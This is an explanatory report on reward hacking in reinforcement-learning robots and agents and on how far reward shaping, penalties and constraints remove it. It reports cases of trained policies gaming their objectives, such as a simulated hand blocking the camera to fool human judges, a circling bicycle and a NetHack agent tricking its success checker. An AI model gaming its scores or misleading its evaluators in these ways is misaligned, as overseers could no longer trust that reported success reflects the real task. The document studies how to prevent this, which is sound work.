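# Can ordinary engineering fixes remove unintended optimisation shortcuts from robots and autonomous systems?

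## What is an unintended shortcut, and what are the ordinary fixes?

Reinforcement learning programs a machine by trial and error. Engineers write a formula that scores behaviour, and a computer searches for a rule for choosing actions that earns a high score. Sometimes the search finds a rule that earns a high score without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and this report calls it a shortcut. Engineers usually respond as they would to any other fault, by looking for the cause, changing something and running the machine again. Whether that is good enough depends on how the score and the behaviour are connected, which is easiest to see in a single robot.

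### How a robot learns from a score

Boston Dynamics sells Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories and walks through mines. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained a neural network to drive all twelve of its leg motors. Fifty times a second the network receives a description of the robot's situation: how fast the body is moving and turning, which way gravity pulls relative to it, the angle and speed of every joint, the network's own previous output, and the velocity that the operator has commanded. This description is the state. (Strictly it is an observation, because the sensors do not capture everything about the surroundings. The textbook by Bista (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the letter s for either.)

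The network's output is the action, one number for each joint. A fixed control law turns that number into a torque:

torque = 60 × (0.2 × action + default angle − measured angle) − 1.5 × joint speed

The first part pulls the joint towards a target angle, as a spring would, and the second damps the motion. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Here, it is the network with its trained weights.

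A reward function returns a number after each step. Miller and colleagues built theirs from sixteen terms. Three concern the job, which is to match the commanded speed and turning rate without moving in other directions. Eight concern style, such as how long each foot stays in the air, how hard it lands and whether it slips. The remaining five discourage jerky commands, high torque and similar strain on the machine. Most of the terms narrow down how the robot should walk, which a commanded speed leaves open. The sum is still a proxy reward, meaning that it only partly matches what the designers want.

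Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 0.995 for a set of simulated robots, so a reward about 138 steps away (3.5 to 14 seconds, depending on the task) counted half as much as an immediate one. Summing rewards over time favours foresight, because a robot that lunges to gain speed at once and then falls loses all the reward it would have gone on collecting with a steady stride.

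Miller and colleagues trained Spot's policy in simulation, where falls don't damage the robot. The training algorithm ran many simulated robots in parallel and adjusted the network's weights to favour actions that led to higher return. Each run lasted at most 20 seconds and stopped early if the body or a leg touched the ground. They varied the terrain, the friction and the robot's mass, and gave it random pushes, so that the policy would not depend on one set of conditions. They then ran the policy on a real Spot, used the recordings to correct the simulator's figures for joint friction and motor limits, and trained again. They note that the reward may need some retuning at this stage. With the final policy, the real Spot ran at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller.

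Customers' robots use a different learned policy alongside an older, hand-designed controller. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, the company trained the policy on more than a million simulations and then, before releasing it, tested it on an internal fleet that runs for over 2,000 hours a week.

The training algorithm has access only to the reward function and the simulator, not to what the engineers want. If an odd behaviour scores better than good walking, training will favour it.

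### A grasp that only looked like one

An unintended shortcut is behaviour that scores highly on the reward function without succeeding at the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the same problem as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

The best-known robot example comes from an attempt to avoid writing a reward function by hand. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, had a person watch two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learned to assign rewards that would explain those choices. If R_A is the total predicted reward over clip A and R_B the total over clip B, the model puts the chance that the person prefers A at

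exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance. The policy then trained on the predicted reward while the person went on comparing new clips. The method had real successes. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, in under an hour of a person's time, and the result was more graceful than what the researchers got from a reward function they had spent two hours writing.

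OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to pick up an object. The trained policy instead placed the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the single viewpoint the judges had. The judges preferred those clips, so the reward predictor learned to score them highly, and the policy received high reward without holding anything.

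The hand was simulated. OpenAI described the tests as covering simulated robotics and Atari games, and Krakovna and colleagues caption the same animation as a simulated robotic hand. Retellings often leave this out, which makes it sound as if the hand was a physical robot.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth, and wrote that this addressed "this particular problem". It published no success rate from before or after the change, so the evidence that the fix worked is OpenAI's own statement and a short animation.

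More comparisons from the same viewpoint would probably not have helped, because the judges liked the grasp they saw and their approval would have reinforced the mistake. Christiano and colleagues found that steady feedback prevents some shortcuts. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Feedback throughout training fixes this kind of fault because a person who sees the rally dislikes it.

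### Telling a shortcut from other faults

Robots misbehave for many reasons, most of them unrelated to shortcuts. One rough check for a shortcut is to compute the reward for a recording of the bad behaviour, using what actually happened rather than what the robot's sensors reported.

If an ordinary coding bug put the wrong sign in Spot's control law, the joints would push away from their targets, the robot would collapse, and its score would drop. A perception error has a similar effect. If the robot's software estimates its speed at two metres per second when the true speed is one, the robot will walk at one when told to walk at two, and a reward computed from the true speed will be lower.

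A goal learned wrongly from a correct reward is harder to spot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) puts such cases in a separate class, where the designer has written the right objective but the system acts badly because it learned from too little data or badly chosen data. Its example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot whose habits are dangerous on a factory floor. Later writers use the name goal misgeneralisation for a narrower version, in which the machine competently pursues the wrong goal. For example, a robot that had only ever found litter beside desks might learn to head for desks. In a room where the litter lay elsewhere, it would correctly receive a low reward for litter collected.

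Shortcuts are awkward to fix because a recording of the behaviour scores well, so further training on the same reward will tend to strengthen it. By contrast, a wider range of training conditions may well fix the robot that heads for desks.

The check isn't perfect, because one fault can lead to another. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, a shortcut that training built on a bug in the simulated physics. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and switches off its own vision so that it won't find any, which an onlooker would mistake for a sensor failure.

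Under this check, a report that a machine already in service behaved strangely on a road or in a warehouse is not enough to establish a shortcut. There must also be evidence that the machine was optimising some objective and that the behaviour served it.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts, sorts shortcuts by where the loophole lies. In one group, the reward is flawed. The behaviour is legitimate under the scoring rules, but the rules do not express the goal, so the usual fix is to change what earns reward. In the other group, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment contains a glitch or leaves out a restriction that everyone took for granted. The usual fix is then to repair the glitch or write down the restriction.

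An example of the second kind comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a software benchmark in which learned policies command small armies in a video game. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalled that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan. When the team looked at the play, they found that the units had left the zone where the learned policies controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought rather well. The designers changed the boundary logic to prevent this handover.

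Dharna and colleagues note that the designers could have penalised the handover instead, and the same behaviour would then have counted as a flaw in the reward. So the label depends partly on which repair the engineers choose. The grasping hand is ambiguous in the same way. Dharna and colleagues list it among the flawed rewards because human approval was the score, but OpenAI repaired it by drawing lines in the scene. The lines changed what the judges could see, which changed their choices and therefore the learned reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating both the reward and the training environment as parts of the task specification. The distinction still helps engineers decide where to look first, as long as they don't expect it to be sharp.

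### The ordinary fixes, and two meanings of "removed"

Engineers have three ordinary responses to a shortcut. They can change the reward by correcting a term or adding a new one, though a reward added as a hint can change which behaviour scores best. They can add a constraint, a limit that the policy must stay within even if exceeding it would score higher, sometimes with separate code that overrides the policy when it reaches the limit. Or they can train a policy, watch what it does, change the set-up and train again. In practice, engineers combine the three. Any change made to stop a known bad behaviour is called a patch.

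Saying that a patch removed the problem can mean that the known shortcut has stopped, or that no shortcut remains, including any that nobody had identified when the engineers made the patch. Engineers can test for the known shortcut by retraining the policy, running it many times and watching for the hand in front of the camera. They can't test for an unidentified shortcut this way because they don't know what to look for, and the score won't reveal it because a shortcut scores well by definition.

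Removing one shortcut does not ensure that a robot learns the intended task. Suppose a true grasp earns 10 points, the camera trick earns 12, and a second shortcut that nobody has seen earns 11. Training produces the camera trick. The engineers cut its score to 2 and retrain, and the hand learns the second shortcut. If that shortcut had earned 9, the hand would have learned to grasp the object. The camera trick disappears in both cases, so the engineers cannot tell from its disappearance whether the hand has learned to grasp. They would have to recognise the second shortcut as wrong when they saw it, and the camera trick had already fooled the people watching.

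Amodei and colleagues also discuss damage that a robot does on the way to its goal. A designer can penalise the robot for knocking over a vase, but that penalty won't discourage it from damaging the electrical socket or the wall, and it may not be feasible to list everything a robot could break.

A clean record does not settle the second question either, because there may be a shortcut that no one has searched hard enough to find. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, so this example also involves only software. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. A new training method appeared to succeed 40 per cent of the time, far more often than earlier methods, but the researchers found that the policy was exploiting a loophole. It stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mould, and began to hallucinate, which in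 this game makes monsters change their appearance at every step. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. Earlier methods had trained in the same environment, but their search was too weak to find the loophole.

Success in the first sense is still useful. When a Spot robot in Boston Dynamics' internal fleet falls and engineers can reproduce the fall in simulation, the company adds it to the training or test scenarios. It says retraining then "robustifies to failure modes we've already seen", which is a modest claim about known faults. Falls are also the easier case, because they are easy to see and the reward already penalises them.

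Dharna and colleagues go further and advise that a newly designed objective should remain untrusted even after extensive testing. Their accounts show that a loophole can persist despite the attention of expert researchers. The accounts don't show how often this happens, because the 26 cases were included for having surprised someone, and the collection doesn't count the patches after which nothing else went wrong.

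## When does changing the reward remove a shortcut?

Engineers usually change a reward function by adding a term, either a reward that steers training towards the task or a penalty that makes the shortcut less rewarding. The added term can also create a new shortcut.

### The brick and the bicycle

Extra rewards are tempting because the natural reward for a task often comes too rarely to learn from. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, and the basic reward was one point for success and zero otherwise. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random and hardly ever stacks the bricks, so nearly every attempt scores zero and provides no information about how to improve.

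Reward shaping avoids this problem by rewarding progress along the way, such as reaching the brick or grasping it. With shaping and a more efficient training algorithm, the simulated arm learned the whole task in under ten million steps. Popov and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to less than ten hours of practice on 16 robots.

However, one reward for this task led the policy to a shortcut. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was based on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. That face is high when the red brick sits on top of a blue one, but also when the red brick lies upside down on the table. The policy learned to flip the brick over, which is much easier than lifting it and lining it up.

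In an older case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a policy first to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The bicycle was a computer simulation, as Randløv (1998) explained to Danish readers in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), though later accounts sometimes call it a robot. At each step the policy received the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were changing. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The only feedback in the balancing task was a penalty for falling, and the policy fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

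Riding a bicycle to a goal is harder to learn from a single reward at the end, so the researchers also rewarded the policy for moving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for moving away. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the policy learned to ride in small circles. It gained reward on the side of each circle where it headed towards the goal and lost none on the other side, so it could go on collecting reward without ever arriving.

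Other designers made the same mistake with different tasks. A soccer robot earned reward for touching the ball, so it stood beside the ball and vibrated. In the video game Coast Runners, a boat earned reward for hitting green blocks along a race track, so it went in circles, hitting the same blocks.

### A hint that leaves the best policy alone

The circling bicycle suggests an obvious repair, which is to charge for retreat as well as pay for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how much to charge. The designer first chooses a potential function, written Φ, which gives every state a number expressing roughly how good it is to be there. Minus the distance to the goal is a natural choice for the bicycle. Whenever the machine moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

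F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the return uses. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The designer can guess Φ badly and the result still holds. Their setting is a Markov decision process, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

The proof is short. Add up the extra rewards over a whole run, discounting each one by when it arrives:

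[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second bracket cancels with the matching term in the third, and so on. In an endless run, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero, provided the potentials are bounded, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's score changes by the same amount, and whichever policy scored best before still does.

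*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) makes the same argument for individual decisions. In any state, shaping shifts the long-run value of every available action by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action is best.

For example, a robot stands two steps from a goal worth 10 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. It can walk to the goal, or step nearer and back again forever. Without shaping, walking to the goal earns 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and going back and forth earns nothing.

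Now add 1 point for each step nearer and charge nothing for stepping back, as with the bicycle. Finishing earns 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 10), or about 11.9. Going back and forth earns 1 point on every other step, which comes to

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

and training will favour it heavily.

With Φ set to minus the distance, the step from distance 2 to distance 1 earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98. Each round trip now earns very little, and repeating it forever earns a total of 2.0. Finishing earns 1.01 + 0.99 × (1 + 10), again about 11.9. Both totals are exactly 2 points, or −Φ(s₀), higher than without shaping.

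| Reward | Back and forth for ever | Walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0 | 9.9 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step nearer | 50.3 | 11.9 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step nearer and minus 1 for each step back | 0.5 | 11.9 |
| Goal, plus F with Φ = −distance | 2.0 | 11.9 |

The third row shows the cruder repair that most people would think of. It works here too, but it fails in other tasks because it leaves out γ. Suppose the starting point has a potential of 0 and standing beside the goal has a potential of 12. Under the cruder rule, the robot gains 12 by walking up to the goal and loses nothing by standing there, but finishing would reduce its total to about 10, so it will stand there. Under the rule of Ng and colleagues, the robot loses 12 − 0.99 × 12 = 0.12 for each step it spends standing, and over an endless wait those losses cancel everything it gained by walking up.

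If episodes end, every terminal state must also have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance (2026)* states. Otherwise the added rewards don't fully cancel, leaving an amount that depends on where the episode ended. If a dead end one step away had a potential of 15 and ended the episode, driving into it would be worth 0.99 × 15, or nearly 15, which is more than a goal worth 10. The same paper notes that the potential may change during training without breaking the guarantee.

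Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. Some of these rewards do no harm, as the third row of the table shows, but the designer can't rule out harm in advance and has to check each task separately.

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map (2018)* shows what such checking involves. It describes a software agent that moved from one street panorama to the next and earned a reward for getting within 100 metres of its goal. To help it learn, the researchers also gave it an early reward within 200 metres, which increased as it got closer and reached half the full reward at 150 metres. They foresaw that the agent might linger to collect early rewards, so they gave the reward only once per panorama and only when the agent was getting closer to the goal. This closed the loophole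 they had foreseen, but a longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one. They were able to describe this smaller loophole because they had thought the reward through.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The theorem concerns the policies that score best, which training may not find. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. A good potential is close to the return that the best policy would collect from each state, but a designer who knew those returns exactly would already have solved the task. In the two-step example, the returns are 9.9 at the start and 10 one step from the goal. With these as the potential, a step forward would give a reward of exactly 0 and a step back a reward of about −0.2, so a single step would be enough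 to show that stepping back is a mistake.

On complicated robots, potential-based shaping can speed up learning only slightly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping in training a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in speed, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling. That fits the theorem, since doubling Φ changes the constant that every policy receives and doesn't change their ranking. An engineer tuning a dozen terms at once benefits from a term whose weight can't spoil the result, even if it doesn't speed up learning.

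A more serious limit is that the theorem also applies when the base reward is mistaken. If the base reward already ranks a shortcut first, potential-based shaping will keep it there. If the Lego arm's base reward is one point for a finished stack, a designer can safely add the height of the bottom face as a potential, and flipping the brick will gain nothing in the long run. But if height is itself the base reward, flipping the brick may well be the best policy, and every hint of the form F adds the same constant to the returns from flipping and stacking. Shaping would also fail to stop the simulated hand from blocking the camera, because the judges' approval was the base reward.

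Potential-based shaping removes shortcuts that an added hint would otherwise create, as in the bicycle case, where the goal was sound but the hint was faulty. Preventing the brick from being flipped requires a different base reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, which rules out flipping, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. The theorem does not help a designer notice which one is missing.

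### Penalties have to change the best policy

Engineers add a penalty to change which policy scores highest, so they can't use a form that preserves the policies' ranking. The penalty has to be large enough to put the intended behaviour ahead. In the earlier example, where a true grasp earns 10 points and the camera trick earns 12, that means a penalty of more than 2 points on the trick. The program that computes the reward must also be able to detect the trick, or it will never apply the penalty.

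Whether a penalty is large depends on the other terms in the reward, because multiplying the whole reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Chen and colleagues, for example, published a reward for simulated city driving that subtracted 10 points for a collision but awarded as many as 5 points every tenth of a second, depending on the car's speed. At the most rewarded speed, a car could regain the 10 points in about a fifth of a second.

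That example comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), in which Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of these closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. From this review they developed eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward function without choosing a training algorithm. Failing any of the first four identifies a problem with the reward itself, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

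| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy alone | At least 13 of 19 publications used shaping; of the 8 examined closely, none discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
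| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of 9 demands safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case; one racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no effect on the score | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
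| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count; penalties for collisions and for repair costs overlap |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the trained policy looks right | All 8 groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description | A missing reward term, discount factor, time step or rule for ending an episode | 9 of 10 publications |

The shaping check tests whether a reward follows the rule of thumb "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Many of the driving rewards broke this rule. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Another penalised any steering away from straight ahead. Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a policy for a racing game, reported that their car stayed near the centre of the track even when a faster line was available,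 because the policy was rewarded for staying there.

A penalty for using fuel might also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues argue that fuel is a real cost. With the right weights, a policy would give up only a negligible amount of safety to save fuel, which is a trade that people would accept. Keeping to the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so a policy that does it better at the expense of everything else is no improvement. The count of 13 depends on judgement, as they admit, because for most of the publications they had to infer which terms were the real objective and which were hints.

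### Is a crash better than staying parked?

The second check uses two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose a car that never leaves its parking place and, as the worse outcome, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination.

They then calculated how each reward function would score the two. One of the reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points for being fully on the pavement, 2 for being fully in the wrong lane, and 0.00002 for a collision that does the maximum damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes at the halfway mark at 60 kilometres per hour gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and a negligible amount for the collision. It scores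 501 in total, while the parked car scores 0.

Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this calculation gave the wrong order. One of the seven was for the racing game, where crashing matters less, and five of the nine were for CARLA. The calculation uses idealised drives, so it doesn't measure how often any trained policy crashed.

A reward can rank crashing above staying parked without making crashing the best policy. Completing the route safely earns 1,003 points with the CARLA reward, about twice as much as crashing halfway, so a policy able to drive perfectly would complete it. But if the policy can't drive perfectly, the reward favours setting off and probably crashing over staying parked. The main advantage of comparing outcomes in pairs is that a designer can find this fault by hand before training anything. However, the designer has to think of the right pair, and might not think of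 an upside-down brick as readily as a parked car or a wreck.

When bad behaviour has already appeared, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recording of it, changing the recording as little as possible to remove what is wrong, and computing the reward for both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. This is more reliable than inspecting the reward function to judge what it might encourage, though someone still has to recognise the behaviour as bad.

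### How many crashes does a penalty allow?

Two reward functions scored the parked car above the crash, and the third check measures how far above. If staying parked scores between a crash and a successful trip, some mixture of successes and crashes has the same average score as staying parked. Any mixture with a smaller share of crashes then scores higher than staying parked.

Isele and colleagues designed one of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection. It charges 0.01 points for every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds, so a success scores 0.8 and a crash halfway across scores −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit runs out scores −1. If p is the share of successful crossings, driving and waiting score the same when

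−1 = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1)

which gives p = 0.8349. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would therefore score higher than a car that stayed put. With about 20 metres to a crossing, the break-even point is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

The other reward came from a system for driving through crowds, and it breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. It was the most cautious of the nine, yet its break-even rate is still 2,000 times the estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is rough because the estimate for the teenagers covers all kinds of roads, the research tasks are short and difficult, and a kilometre of intersections is more dangerous than a kilometre of motorway. But the gap is large enough to allow for a lot of error.

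The same sum shows how heavy a penalty would need to be. If C is the charge for a collision at the intersection, the crash rate at which driving and waiting score the same is

1.8 / (C + 0.9)

With C at 10, this is about one crossing in six. It falls to one in 56 when C is 100 and one in 556 when C is 1,000. C would have to be around 180,000 to hold the car to the drunk teenager's standard of roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. A designer who picks a round number because it seems severe can easily be wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

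Driving rewards are hard to design partly because their terms have different units, with no obvious exchange rate between minutes, traffic fines and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money. The US Department of Transportation already values reductions in the risk of death, at the equivalent of 11.6 million dollars per life in 2020. Even a term with natural units can be misleading. For example, rewarding the fraction of the route completed gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

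Researchers keep collision penalties low because the policy drives badly at the start of training, and a penalty heavy enough for a finished car can stop the policy from improving. With C at 1,000, a policy that crashes on one crossing in 50 scores about −19, compared with −1 for never moving. Training may therefore settle on never moving, and the car won't get the practice it needs.

Knox and colleagues think designers can avoid this problem by separating the objective from the help given in training. Designers would set the true penalty at the level people want, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. Once the penalty reaches that value, the best policy in training is again the best policy for the true reward. Designers could also start with a policy that already drives reasonably well. Knox and colleagues proposed both as ideas, and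 left it to later work to show that a policy can learn to drive from a reward that passes the first three checks.

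## What can a hard constraint do that a penalty cannot?

A hard constraint lets the designer limit a car's crashes directly, for instance to one collision per 2,000 kilometres, and keep that limit separate from the reward. To make crashes rare with a penalty, the designer has to work out its size, such as 180,000 points per collision, from the other terms in the reward, and do so again whenever any of them changes.

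Training will still favour a shortcut if it gains more reward than the penalty takes away. A hard constraint is supposed to rule out the shortcut however much reward it would gain. Engineers' methods for imposing constraints achieve this to different degrees, and the most common one is a penalty whose size a computer adjusts.

### A penalty that sets its own size

In a constrained problem, each step produces a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be the energy used, or 1 for every collision. If J_R is a policy's expected return and J_C its expected total cost, training should

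maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where d is the limit. Standard training algorithms maximise a single number, so the Lagrangian method combines the two:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ itself:

new λ = max(0, λ + β(J_C − d))

where β is a small step size. While the policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive and λ rises. When the cost drops below the limit, λ falls again.

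For example, suppose a robot walking at speed v earns 8v − v² points and uses v² watts, and the limit is 4 watts. Without a limit, the best speed is 4, which uses 16 watts. For a given λ, the best speed is 4 / (1 + λ). With β at 0.05, and assuming that the policy reaches the best speed in every round, training goes like this:

| Round | λ | Speed | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 16.0 |
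| 2 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

A designer who had guessed a fixed penalty weight of 1 would have got the same robot. But suppose someone later doubles the reward for speed, to 16v − v². With the fixed weight, the best speed goes back up to 4 and the robot uses 16 watts, four times the limit. With the constraint, λ rises to 3 and the robot still walks at speed 2. The designer still has to choose d, but d is in watts and doesn't depend on the rest of the reward.

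### What a limit on the average lets through

J_C is an average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still break the rule in some runs. In the earlier example of the grasping hand, the camera trick earned 12 points and a true grasp earned 10. Suppose the trick has a cost of 1 and the limit is an average of 0.1 per attempt. The best policy then performs the trick in one attempt out of ten, the most the limit allows, and averages 10.2 points, compared with 10 for always grasping.

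Limiting only the total is harmless for energy, because battery drain depends on the total, but it could allow a single spike of torque that damages a motor. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits how often violations happen, whatever their size. Under its definition, a torque of 9 newton-metres against a limit of 3 counts as a violation even if the torque is low for the rest of the run.

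The definition still permits some rate of violation, and small percentages can be misleading. A robot that exceeds its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time does so for 18 seconds in every hour of walking.

### Constraints and penalties on real robots

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared constraints with penalties for reducing the power BRUCE uses to walk. BRUCE is a humanoid robot that is 70 centimetres tall and weighs 4.8 kilograms. For the constrained policy, they took energy out of the reward and limited the motors to 60 joules over a 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts, at a walking speed of 0.1 metres per second. Another constraint kept the gait symmetrical. For the penalised policy, they left energy in the reward and tried nine weights for it between 0.001 and 0.1.

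In simulation, none of the nine penalty weights gave a good trade-off between energy use and stability. Light penalties failed to reduce energy use, and heavy ones made the robot fall often. The constrained policy settled at about 60 joules and stayed upright with three step sizes for the multiplier, the largest a hundred times the smallest.

They then ran both policies on the real robot, along with a conventional controller that plans its steps from a model of the robot. Each had ten runs of ten seconds.

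| Controller on the real BRUCE | Speed (m/s) | Motor power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 0.124 | 9.1 ± 5.0 |
| Learned, energy penalty | 0.126 | 3.9 ± 1.8 |
| Learned, energy constraint | 0.122 | 1.7 ± 0.8 |

The constrained policy used less than half the power of the penalised one. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because the spread is wide and Huang and colleagues picked runs with similar speeds from a larger set of experiments. The gap was smaller in the simulator where both policies trained, at 2.2 watts against 3.1.

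The constraint still needed tuning. Huang and colleagues chose the 60-joule limit by trying five values from 20 to 100 joules and picking the lowest at which the robot still learned to stay upright. But an engineer can reason about joules more easily than about a weight of 0.015. Kim, Oh and colleagues had earlier trained controllers for several real legged robots with constraints, and needed to tune only one reward coefficient (*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, 2023).

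A fixed penalty can also work if someone finds the right weight. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a simulated 60-kilogram quadruped to walk without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). They chose each method's settings by grid search. The best fixed penalty produced only three violations in 25,000 time steps, including training.

Many constrained methods break their limits during training. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite results for quadrupeds in which three such methods did so between about 300 and 1,300 times per 1,000 episodes. One possible reason is that λ starts at zero, as the table of multipliers above shows, and the policy keeps breaking the limit until λ has grown large enough. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but they may destroy a heavy robot that learns on a real floor.

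Their own method reacts faster. As the robot approaches a limit, the method moves weight from the reward to the penalties in proportion to the square of the fraction of the limit used. With only one limit, a robot at half its permitted tilt has a quarter of the weight on the penalty, and a robot at the limit has all of it there. A real quadruped using this method learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling.

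A penalty can therefore hold a limit in some cases, and the practical advantage of a constraint is that nobody has to find the right penalty weight. But none of these experiments started with an existing shortcut. They measured whether a robot stayed within a limit on energy or tilt, which is a simpler question than whether it did the task as intended.

### Ending the episode

A blunter rule ends the episode as soon as the policy breaks a limit, so the policy loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. For a robot that earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, that future reward is worth about 100 points, so breaking the limit to gain 12 points isn't worthwhile. If the designer doubles every reward, the loss doubles too, so the rule doesn't need retuning.

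Ending the episode when the robot breaks a limit deters it only if it would have gained reward by continuing. If the reward consists mostly of penalties, so that the robot loses 1 point per step, ending the episode 100 steps early saves it 100 points, and training will favour breaking the limit as early as possible. Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards are never negative.

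Strict termination can also stop a robot from learning. Chane-Sane and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged robot more than 60 limits and ended the reward whenever it broke any of them. The resulting policy received no reward. They suggest this was because an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never gets a reward to learn from.

Their solution was to make termination probabilistic. The larger the violation, the higher the probability of losing future reward, up to a ceiling that rises from 5 to 25 per cent over training. In practice the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by one minus this probability, rather than ending the episode at random. If the ceiling is 25 per cent and a violation is half as large as the worst in recent training, the policy loses 12.5 per cent of its current and future reward. Only a few limits, such as the ban on hitting the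 ground with a knee, have a ceiling of 100 per cent.

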